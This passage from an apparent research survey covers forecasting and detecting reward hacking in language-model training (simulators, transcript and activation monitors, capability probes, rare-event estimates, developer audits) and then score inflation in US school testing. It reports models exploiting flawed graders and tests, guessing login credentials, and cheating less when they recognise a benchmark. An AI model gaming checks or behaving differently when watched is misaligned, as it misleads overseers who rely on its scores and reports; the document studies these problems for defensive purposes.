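The sampling step draws simulated replies from those probabilities. If each reply to a prompt has a 2% chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 28% with 16 replies and 73% with 64. Such chance discoveries are one reason hacking starts at different times in repeated runs of the same plan. They may also explain why Deng and colleagues found that more replies per prompt could make hacking start earlier.

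The update step changes the probabilities in response to the sampled batch $B_t$. In simplified form,

$$S_{t+1}\propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the table at step $t$ and $\odot$ means that each entry is multiplied separately. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fit these effects to records of real training runs, then repeat the simulation many times to obtain a range of onsets.

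They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when reward hacking would begin under eight new training plans for the larger model. For comparison, they also estimated each plan's onset from five real runs. They checked both estimates against five other real runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Estimate from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
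| Loss when predicting early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across plans | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can predict onset more accurately than real runs here because onsets vary so much that the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate. SimHack generates 100 simulated runs for each plan. One of the eight plans has zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold. The study assigns such runs an onset at the final step. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

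The loss for early onsets scores predictions of the step by which hacking dominates a fifth of runs, and it penalises predictions that are too late more than those that are too early. A cautious developer would care about this step more than the median. SimHack predicted it only slightly better than five real runs did, and did worse on three of the eight plans.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four promising prompt orders from a set they had designed by hand. In real training, these orders left the loophole open, but hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four simpler orders. Before the onset, accuracy on genuine solutions was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The simpler orders included one that put the most hackable prompts first and one that put easy prompts first, so the 96.6% figure does not measure the gain over an ordinary random order.

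The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one real run of the larger model took about 49, so simulating three plans instead of running them could save more GPU time than the reference runs used. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to measure the starting probabilities. The researchers sampled 1,024 replies for each of 992 prompts, about a million in total and roughly 20 times as many as in an average run of the larger model. They can reuse those samples for every plan that begins with the same policy.

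SimHack also needs a detector that already recognises the hacks, to label the replies in the reference runs and the starting sample. In this study, the researchers knew the loophole and had a full set of hidden tests. The method therefore suits flaws that a developer can detect but has not managed to remove. It cannot predict the spread of a hack that the detector labels as a correct solution.

### Which flaw, and how soon

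Exposure ranks a judge's known flaws by which one a policy will probably exploit first, so it can guide repairs. SimHack treats all recognised hacks as one category and compares training plans, so it is more useful for choosing a prompt order or deciding how long to train. Exposure needs only a judge audit and a sample of replies, while SimHack needs complete records of earlier runs in the same environment.

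Their predicted onsets are not comparable either. Lyu and colleagues define onset as a rise of 5 percentage points in one pattern, while Deng and colleagues set it at the point where half of all replies are hacks. Correct solutions could start to decline well before that point, so a developer who trained up to SimHack's predicted onset might already have missed the start of the decline.

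## Probing a model during training for hacking not yet visible

During training, developers can test saved checkpoints of the model instead of relying on a forecast made beforehand. The simplest test is to count how often the model already hacks. Some researchers also look for abilities or internal changes that come before hacking. These are worth measuring only if they give an earlier warning than the hacking rate, which depends partly on how low a hacking rate a detector can pick up.

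### Detecting hacks in transcripts

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf language models as hack detectors. Each model estimated the probability that a response was a hack for 5,021 labelled examples from six public datasets, where each example paired a task with one response. Across all examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At a 50% alarm threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

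Most detectors did worse on the two datasets in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over many turns. The four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two datasets than on the others, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. The two datasets also differ from the others in transcript length, types of hack and labelling, so tool use may not be the only cause.

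Most of the evidence was in the models' actions rather than their written reasoning. On 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 with full transcripts, 0.950 with the reasoning removed and 0.645 with the reasoning alone.

Rare hacking is hard to detect even with a good detector. If half the examples were hacks, Gemini's accuracy of 93.4% implies that it caught about 89% of them. If a policy that never hacked began to hack in 0.5% of its replies, the share of replies that Gemini flags would rise only from 2.2% to 2.6%. A developer would need about 10,000 replies from each checkpoint for that difference to reach two standard errors, even if the false-alarm rate stayed constant as the policy changed.

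### Detecting hacks in activations

A detector can also use the model's internal activations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses them as features, only a few of which are active at a time. A simple classifier then used these features to estimate, for each token, the probability that the activations came from the hacking version. The monitor averaged these probabilities over the reply and several layers, and flagged the reply if the average was at least 0.5.

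The researchers then tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of data. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.91 when 5% of the examples were hacks, and between 0.86 and 0.94 when 90% were. But the monitor had learned to tell two training sets apart, so it may have picked up differences in style as well as hacking.

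The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. A monitor like this can therefore raise an alarm before a reply is finished. This does not show that it can warn before a policy starts to hack, because Wilhelm and colleagues compared finished models rather than checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used activation monitors during reinforcement learning. The monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses after their scores had helped to shape the reward, but a fixed set cannot include new hacks the policy learned during training.

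### Asking a checkpoint about known hacks

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a learned ability that precedes frequent hacking. This ability, which they call PRIME, has three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether a flawed test would accept it, and explaining how an incorrect solution could pass the test.

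The main experiment used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite (the proxy tests) with three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The gold score came from the complete test suite (the gold tests). A solution was a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy tests and less than 10% on the gold tests.

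At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and finished solutions. They asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass such a test and still fail the task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 5. Because the solutions stayed the same, any change in the scores came from the model's answers and not from the programs it was writing at the time.

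The combined score is the share of the $N$ hacks in this fixed set for which all three answers scored at least 4:

$$\Phi_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t}\ge 4,\;P_{i,t}\ge 4,\;E_{i,t}\ge 4\right].$$

Here $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores for correctness, proxy acceptance and exploit explanation at step $t$, and the bracket is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If all three hold for 35 out of 100 hacks, the combined score is 0.35.

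The scoring rules reward clear, specific answers and bar judges from using test results, so a confident mistake can score well. The model's correctness score passed the study's threshold at step 27, but at step 40 its reasoning still treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and the model identified 74% of the hacks as failing the task. An early rise in the correctness score therefore shows that the model gives clear verdicts, which may still be wrong.

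### How much warning the probes gave

The three abilities emerged in order, all before frequent hacking. The threshold for each question was a score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sustained hacking began when at least 25% of the policy's own solutions were hacks in two consecutive evaluations.

| Event | Training step (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Correctness score passes its threshold | 27 |
| Proxy-acceptance score passes its threshold | 47 |
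| Gold score peaks | 100 |
| Exploit-explanation score passes its threshold | 103 |
| Combined score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

The combined score reached the alarm level of 0.35 about 24 steps after the gold score had peaked and 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The gold pass rate fell from 49% at its peak to 12%, while the proxy pass rate rose to 86%. A developer who stopped training at the alarm would have avoided most of the hacking but would already have passed the best checkpoint. Solutions that passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests became more common before outright hacks took over. The study did not count these solutions as hacks, but they probably caused some of the early loss of quality.

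The correctness and proxy-acceptance scores rose well before the gold peak. But a programmer needs both skills to write good code, so their appearance is no reason to stop training. Beigi and colleagues describe the 0.35 threshold as descriptive rather than fixed in advance, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events.

A stronger result is that the combined score predicted future hacking better than the current hacking rate did by itself. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking and recorded the average hacking rate 20 steps later:

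| Combined score | Hacking now below 5% | Hacking now 5–15% | Hacking now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Among checkpoints that showed almost no hacking, those with a high probe score reached a hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those with a low score. They also overtook low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time. A developer who watched only current behaviour would have misjudged which of these two groups would later hack more.

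The comparison holds the current hacking rate constant but not the training step. The combined score rises during training, so quiet checkpoints with high scores are likely to come later in training. The step number alone might therefore predict some of the difference. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so 200 checkpoints provide far fewer than 200 independent tests.

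Beigi and colleagues also measured the three abilities in the model's activations. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones to get a direction, then tracked how strongly other checkpoints' activations pointed in that direction. These signals appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, four to seven steps before the corresponding answers passed their thresholds. But the researchers calculated the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, well after hacking had become frequent, so a developer could use them for early warning only in a later run of the same kind.

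Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a separate test fell only from 61% to 59%. This is evidence that the directions contribute to hacking rather than merely accompany it. But removing them doesn't solve the problem, because many of the hacks it prevented became ordinary failures.

### What happened when the reward changed

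Lead times from runs that end in hacking give no information about false alarms. A better test is to change the reward partway through training. At step 180, when the combined score was 0.74 and the hacking rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward.

With two of the three flaws fixed, hacking shifted to the one that remained. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the model used it more. This warning was shorter than in the original run, and the policy was already hacking.

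When the researchers switched to the gold reward, the hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. That score was a false alarm as a forecast of hacking under the repaired reward. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed reward, and hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low hacking rate after a repair therefore does not mean the policy has returned to its earlier state, and a developer should be wary of moving such a model to another environment with similar flaws.

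It is less clear that the ability behind the combined score caused the fast return. The policy was still hacking 3% of the time, and training can quickly amplify even a small share of rewarded hacks. A copy trained on random rewards could help distinguish these explanations. Its combined score dropped to about 0.15, while 4–7% of its replies still looked like hacks. If hacking returned just as fast in that copy, the leftover hacks would be the more likely cause.

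The score is also hard to compare across models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model finished training with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%, while the 14-billion-parameter model finished with 0.78 and 65%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a hacking rate of only 48% despite the highest score in that comparison, 0.82. A developer would probably need to set the alarm threshold separately for each model, using earlier runs that hacked. The method also requires a set of known hacks to ask about, and all the evidence comes from programming tasks with flaws that the researchers chose.

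### Estimating the rate of very rare hacks

EleutherAI took a different approach, which was to estimate how likely a policy is to hack when hacks are still too rare to count. Its method, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Someone starts the model's reasoning with a borrowed opening that tends to lead to an exploit, lets the model finish, and gives each exploit a weight according to how likely the model was to write that opening itself. For $m$ attempts at one problem, the estimate is

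$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The borrowed opening is $y_i$, $p$ is its probability under the model being tested, and $q$ is its probability under the model that supplied it.

Suppose a model writes a certain opening once in 10,000 replies and then exploits the test 20% of the time. Its exploit rate through this opening is 0.002%, so ordinary sampling would find about one such exploit in 50,000 replies. If a second model writes the opening half the time, and the first model continues 1,000 of the second model's openings, about 100 of the replies will contain the exploit. Each exploit is weighted by the first model's probability of writing the opening divided by the second's, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.002%, which matches the true rate.

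The openings must lead to exploits but still be natural for the model under test. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of that model on exploits with the reasoning left out, then had the copy write reasoning before its solutions. The copy learned to exploit, but its reasoning still sounded like the original model's. Early in training, five-word openings from the copy led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model under test was also far more likely to write the copy's openings itself than Sonnet's.

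The experiment used a 20-billion-parameter model and programming problems whose checkers each had a known flaw. The prompts contained hints about the flaw. EleutherAI trained the model on one set of exploit types and measured its behaviour on others:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
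| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimates were far too low through checkpoint 15, and between checkpoints 6 and 15 they fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. A probability can't exceed 100%, but the formula can produce a figure of 140% when a few exploits with very large weights dominate the sum.

In the invented example, suppose the model also exploits the test in 0.03% of replies that begin in any other way, which raises its true rate to about 0.032%. About 500 of the 1,000 borrowed openings will be ordinary ones like these, and there is an 86% chance that none of them leads to an exploit. If none does, the estimate stays near 0.002%, about 16 times too low. A single exploit among them would have a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to 0.2%, about six times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, but most of them are too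 low.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would exceed a 10% rate at some point in training. The AUROC was 0.90 with data up to about step 5 and 1.00 with data up to about step 14. With openings from Claude, the AUROCs were 0.27 and 0.52.

That perfect AUROC is based on only 16 cases. Exploits became common in six of them and did not in the other ten. Eight of those ten came from control models that trained on other data and never learned to exploit, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. Only 12 of the 60 pairs used to calculate the AUROC compared two exploit types in the same model. The fine-tuning data also contained exploits, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to find them itself, so the rise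 may be less smooth there.

### Exploits that come before reasoning about them

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model understands exploits before it uses them. In the PRIME experiment, the model could explain exploits about 60 steps before it used them often. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind actual exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and found that the earliest ones mostly had none. Such words were missing from three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, from 62.5% of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, and from 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the checker wrongly accepted. This is also why openings that talked heavily about exploits missed them.

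The results are compatible because the PRIME study dates when hacking became frequent, not when it first occurred. One of its examples shows the model using the equal-to-anything object at step 40 and describing it as a legitimate way to ensure equality. The model only later acknowledged in its reasoning that the trick failed the task. EleutherAI's word search would probably have counted the step-40 reply as containing no exploit reasoning. Plausibly, a policy finds a hack by chance, earns reward for it, becomes able to explain it, and then uses it widely. If so, probes for understanding can warn that hacking is about to spread, but finding the first hacks requires checking the solutions.

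Questioning the policy directly gives more warning than reading its reasoning. In the PRIME experiment, about a third of the exploit explanations the model gave under direct questioning were absent from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. Monitors often read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is unclear whether training on hackable rewards adds to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examined checkpoints from such training on a different task, detecting hidden influences on a model's coding choices. Detection from the reasoning fell from 75% to 25% in one model but stayed between 88% and 94% in another, and both samples were small.

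### Hacking rates that developers report

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes regular audits of the agents' transcripts for hacking during reinforcement learning. The developers used the audits to find and repair weak environments. An automated grader gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero, and their share stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. That figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed, which could still earn reward. If the grader caught only half of all hacks, the true share could have been close to 4%.

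Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model successfully cheated in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But some computer-use environments had mistakenly rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related hacking spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic then audited every environment in the computer-use mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs, though this model had already been trained on them.

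As an earlier sign, Anthropic also tracks how often the model's output mentions a grader that the prompt did not describe. Another Claude model reads the training transcripts and flags these cases. This resembles PRIME's question about whether a test would accept a solution, but requires no special prompts. Anthropic believes most of the flagged cases did not involve gaming the grader, so the sign would have low precision as an alarm for hacking.

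*Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also searched that model's training transcripts for internal features linked to reward hacking. The system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them for concerning behaviour. This is a good way to choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags can't be used as a hacking rate if the percentile is recalculated for each sample, because about 1% of transcripts will exceed it whether hacking is rising or falling.

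Rates measured in separate test environments have another weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that added one line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A falling rate across checkpoints could therefore mean that the policy hacks less, or that it has become better at recognising tests. Measuring the rate with and without such a line at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

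## Checking high-stakes test scores against a second test

A school can raise its test results by teaching the subject better or by preparing students for the patterns of one test. Only better knowledge of the subject should also raise scores on a different test, so researchers compare the trend on the high-stakes test with the trend on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that matters much less to schools. The audit test is a held-out measure, like the gold score in the AI experiments. Score inflation is any gain in scores that exceeds the gain in students' mastery of the subject.

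*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two ways in which teachers can inflate scores without cheating. In reallocation, teachers shift lesson time from topics the test omits to topics it usually covers. Students learn the favoured topics, but their total score no longer represents the whole subject. In coaching, teachers exploit incidental details of the test. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who memorises those ratios can answer the usual question without being able to apply the theorem to any other triangle.

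### State tests and the national assessment

The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It normally tests reading and maths in grades 4 and 8 every two years, and samples about 1,750 students from 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. NAEP publishes results for states and some large urban districts but not for schools or students, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. States give their own tests to nearly all students in grades 3 to 8 every year and use the results to hold schools to account. In Texas, according to RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, students also had to pass the state test to graduate, and scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay.

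Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Across four states in the 1990s, gains on state tests exceeded NAEP gains by an average of 0.08 standard deviations every two years, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Andrew Ho found the same average gap across 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

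Jacob also used data on individual questions to examine why scores in Texas had risen faster on the state test than on NAEP. Obvious differences between the tests, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the gap. Differences in skills and format accounted for it among fourth-graders but not among eighth-graders. The fourth-grade result could still reflect teaching to the test, because the same pattern would appear if teachers neglected skills that the state test omits.

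### The average gap from 2009 to 2024

The earlier comparisons did not allow for measurement error. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) allowed for it, using data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for both subjects and both grades from 2009 to 2024. A new state test or pass mark could by itself create a gap between state and NAEP results, so they used only periods when a state's scores remained comparable. They also left out the change from 2019 to 2022 because it spanned three years and the pandemic. This left 628 pairs of two-year changes, each with one change on NAEP and one on the state test.

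Their model splits each observed change into three parts:

$$\hat\delta_{ts}=\gamma_t+u_{ts}+e_{ts}.$$

Here $\hat\delta_{ts}$ is the observed change on test $t$ in state $s$, in standard deviations of student scores, and $\gamma_t$ is the average true change on that test across states. The term $u_{ts}$ is the state's true change minus that average, and $e_{ts}$ is measurement error. The average excess is $\gamma_{\text{state test}}-\gamma_{\text{NAEP}}$.

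That excess was 0.051 standard deviations per two years over the whole period and 0.047 since 2015. Since 2015, state test scores have risen by an average of 0.029 every two years while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.018. One would expect a rising proxy and a falling audit measure beyond a turning point, but the comparison does not show that pressure on state tests caused NAEP scores to fall. The recent excess was larger in reading (about 0.06 in both grades) than in maths (0.026 in grade 4 and 0.041 in grade 8).

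The state tests were still useful despite the inflation. Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between true changes on the two tests, so states that improved more on one usually improved more on the other. Because an excess that is the same everywhere can be subtracted, the researchers corrected for the average excess. They also shrank extreme changes towards the average. They could then estimate a state's true NAEP change from its state test with a typical error of 0.033, compared with 0.047 for NAEP's own estimate. Combining the two tests reduced the error to 0.027.

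The estimated correlation depends on linking error, which states do not report. Each year's test contains new questions, so test developers use a set of repeated questions to place its scores on the old scale. If that set is unrepresentative, the average for the whole state shifts, and testing more students does not reduce the error. Reardon and colleagues estimated linking error from differences between grades. Two-year score changes in the same state and subject had a variance across grades of about 0.0042, of which 0.0004 to 0.0011 was real, judging by NAEP results. That leaves a linking-error variance of about 0.003 to 0.004. If they had assumed no linking error, the estimated correlation would have been only 0.58, but the average excess would have been the same.

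### Why one state's gap is mostly noise

The reliability of a trend is the share of its variation between states that reflects real differences. It was only 0.45 for two-year NAEP trends and between 0.49 and 0.61 for state tests. The gap between a NAEP trend and a state test trend contains the errors of both.

Suppose that a state has no score inflation and that its students improve equally on both tests. NAEP's typical error is 0.047, and a linking-error variance of 0.0035 gives the state test an error of about 0.059. The error in the gap is therefore

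$$\sqrt{0.047^2+0.059^2}\approx 0.076.$$

If the errors are normally distributed, this state would show a gap of at least 0.05 about one time in four and at least 0.10 about one time in eleven. A state with a true excess of 0.05 would appear to have no inflation about one time in four.

The model's estimates imply that only about a fifth to a third of the variation in gaps is real. If the real share is a quarter and a state has an observed gap of 0.15, three times the average of 0.05, the best guess for its real gap is 0.05 plus a quarter of the extra 0.10, or 0.075. The average across states is much more certain. If the 327 gaps recorded since 2015 were independent, their mean would have a standard error of about 0.005.

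An analyst watching one state benefits only slowly from waiting longer, because each year's linking adds new error. The table assumes that inflation continues at the average rate and that errors are independent. The last column averages reading and maths in grades 4 and 8.

| Years | Expected gap | Standard error, one grade and subject | Standard error, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
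| 4 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.140 | 0.070 |

The expected gap in a single grade and subject is still less than two standard errors after ten years, but it passes that threshold after four years when all four grade-subject combinations are pooled. Many states change their tests before then. Since 2015, only about two-thirds of state tests have remained comparable for one two-year period.

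Severe inflation can show up sooner. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites a state where fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores did not rise. More years of NAEP data would not show which schools were responsible, because NAEP has no school-level results.

Noise also undermines a rule that a panel convened by NAEP's governing board proposed in 2001. Under the rule, any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. If students' true NAEP performance had not changed, sampling error would still produce an apparent rise about half the time, so the rule would confirm about half of all completely spurious gains.

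### Explanations other than inflation

Reardon and colleagues describe the average excess without assigning it a cause. The two tests may cover different content or demand different kinds of thinking, and a state that teaches its own curriculum better should gain more on its own test. The excess could also come from narrow test preparation, extra attention to selected students, changes in who takes the test, or cheating.

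Whether a difference in content between the two tests is harmless depends on what people use the score to claim. If a state claims only that students have improved on the topics in its test, neglecting other topics does not make the claim false, but those topics matter if the state claims that students have improved at maths. Koretz and Béguin therefore argue that analysts should define the intended claim before choosing an audit test.

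Effort is another possible cause, since students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. If low effort reduced NAEP scores by 0.20 standard deviations in both years, it would not affect their trend. But if the reduction grew from 0.20 to 0.25, that change alone would produce the average two-year excess. Koretz and Béguin consider effort a smaller problem for trends than for comparisons at a single point in time, but they do not rule it out.

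### The dispute over stakes and security

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that lax security causes score inflation, whatever the stakes. His main evidence comes from John Cannell, a physician who found in the 1980s that every state reported above-average results for its elementary students on commercial tests. School districts bought and ran these tests themselves, and could see the questions beforehand and reuse them for years. Only one of these tests carried formal consequences. In *Koretz's Big Con*, Phelps uses this history to dispute that trends on tests without stakes are steady enough to serve as an audit.

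The objection applies to audit tests that districts run themselves, but much less to NAEP. Phelps himself notes that schools have neither the opportunity nor the motive to manipulate tests such as NAEP, which outsiders administer to samples that nobody can trace to a school. The dispute is also partly about what "high stakes" means. Phelps counts only consequences set out in law or regulations, whereas some earlier researchers included newspaper coverage. Administrators who inflated scores on the tests Cannell studied to gain good publicity were under pressure to raise a proxy, even if no law rewarded them for it.

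Phelps also ran a regression on the 20 states with enough data. Scores on the commercial tests were about 6.5 percentage points less inflated in states that also had a high-stakes test (p = 0.09). The regression did not include scores from the high-stakes tests, so it provides little evidence about inflation on those tests. It also does not support the security explanation, because tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, although the estimate was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.61). Phelps acknowledges that the data are a poor test of that explanation, because some states may have described the security of a different test.

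In the regression, a low NAEP score was the strongest predictor of inflation. But Phelps had calculated inflation by subtracting each state's NAEP advantage from its advantage on the commercial test. If a state's NAEP score was too low by chance, its commercial test scores would therefore seem more inflated.

Phelps also cites a review of studies of the SAT, a university entrance test, which found that coaching raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in maths. Koretz and colleagues reply that test preparation in schools is a different process from SAT coaching. They also consider the SAT evidence weaker, because it relies on statistical adjustments to make coached and uncoached students comparable. The maths effect is still about three times the average two-year excess on state tests, so even modest coaching effects could explain that excess.

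Cheating could also explain a gap between high-stakes and NAEP results, and comparing the two tests doesn't show whether the cause is cheating or coaching. Investigators can look for cheating in patterns of answers, but they need specially designed questions to detect coaching.

### Audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose putting such questions in the high-stakes test itself and call the result a self-monitoring assessment. Some audit questions cover important topics that the test usually omits. Others cover a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way, such as a Pythagoras question that allows a calculator and has no whole-number answer. The same students answer the audit questions and the usual questions in the same sitting, which avoids most differences in effort and in who takes the test.

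Audit questions may be harder than the usual ones, so poor results on them do not prove inflation. Suppose students in one school answer 70% of the usual questions and 60% of the audit questions correctly, while those in another school answer 80% and 58%. The gaps are 10 and 22 points. An analyst who does not know how large the gap would be without coaching can interpret only the 12-point difference between the schools.

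Including audit questions from a test's first year would supply that baseline. But the designers would not yet know which patterns teachers would exploit, and coaches could study the audit questions too. If the designers wait a few years, they can examine past papers and preparation books, but they will no longer be able to collect a baseline. Coaching may also have made the repeated questions easier, and the linking process would then count score inflation as real progress and build it into the scale. Without a baseline, analysts can still compare schools or groups of students, or try both sets of questions on students in another place where the test has no stakes.

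Koretz and colleagues tested the idea in three pilot studies of New York's maths tests, where officials already accepted that scores were inflated. Over the first three years of the state's eighth-grade test, average scores rose nearly seven times as much as NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. The first pilot added six audit questions to a separate trial test given to small samples of students, who may not have tried hard. The second put up to four audit questions in each version of the real test. The third drew on the state's own attempt to make its test less predictable, using questions on standards the state had not tested before.

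The researchers expected larger gaps among students who had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before, because schools benefit most from raising those students' scores. They also expected larger gaps in poorer schools, where earlier studies had found more test preparation. Many of the trials showed the expected patterns, but some found no effect. The result for students near the mark is more informative, because their scores matter directly to schools, whereas poverty could affect performance on unfamiliar questions for other reasons.

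The null results are only weak evidence against the method, because each student got few audit questions. The difference between a student's two scores was so noisy that some estimates of its reliability were below zero. The positive results don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a sound test, because all three pilots took place where scores were already known to be inflated.

An earlier analysis of the New York tests, which Koretz and colleagues cite, also points to predictable questions. Black and Hispanic students had been catching up with white students on the state's maths tests because they were improving on regularly tested standards. In Kentucky, a 1998 study compared new questions with reused ones. In three of four maths comparisons, new questions were modestly harder, relative to reused ones, in schools with larger score gains than in schools with smaller gains. It found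 no such relationship in reading.

The Institute of Education Sciences' grant description, *Developing More Effective Test Based Accountability*, presents self-monitoring assessments as a way to find score inflation in particular schools. That would overcome a major limitation of NAEP, but the pilots examined patterns across groups of students and did not test how accurately the assessments flag individual schools.

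Koretz and Béguin also foresaw a political obstacle, because everyone in the system benefits from larger score gains and audit questions can only reduce those gains or leave them unchanged. They therefore thought the method would need a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the results. In a 2020 blog post, quoted in a compilation by the Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that such redesigns had prompted little further research and had not affected practice.

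## Testing whether a measure loses its link to the goal once rewarded

Audit tests in schools show whether average scores have risen too fast. Economists also check whether the places that do well on a proxy are still the ones with good true outcomes once the proxy earns rewards.

### Why a good track record is not enough

Organisations often choose a proxy because it has tracked the true outcome well in the past. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, give customer satisfaction as an example of how this can go wrong. Satisfaction may reveal a lot about how well sales staff do their jobs until their pay depends on it. They can then raise it by cutting prices or giving products away. Staff had less reason to do this before, so past data would contain few such cases and could not have revealed the problem.

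A correlation also reflects events that staff do not control. In a booming town, a job-training centre will place more people in work and its trainees will earn more, so placements and earnings rise together. But this does not show whether staff efforts to raise placements would also raise earnings. Distortion depends on the effects of those efforts, and past data may show little about them.

### The change-in-association test

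Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose a way to detect distortion without knowing what people do to raise the proxy. An analyst compares the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome under two reward schemes, the second of which gives the proxy more weight relative to other measures. The analyst has to assume that any change in the correlation comes from people's response to the new incentives. If the correlation is lower under the second scheme, the proxy is distorted.

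People can raise their scores on a distorted measure in ways that do little for the true outcome, and some have more opportunity to do so than others. As the reward grows, scores depend more on those differences in opportunity and less on real performance.

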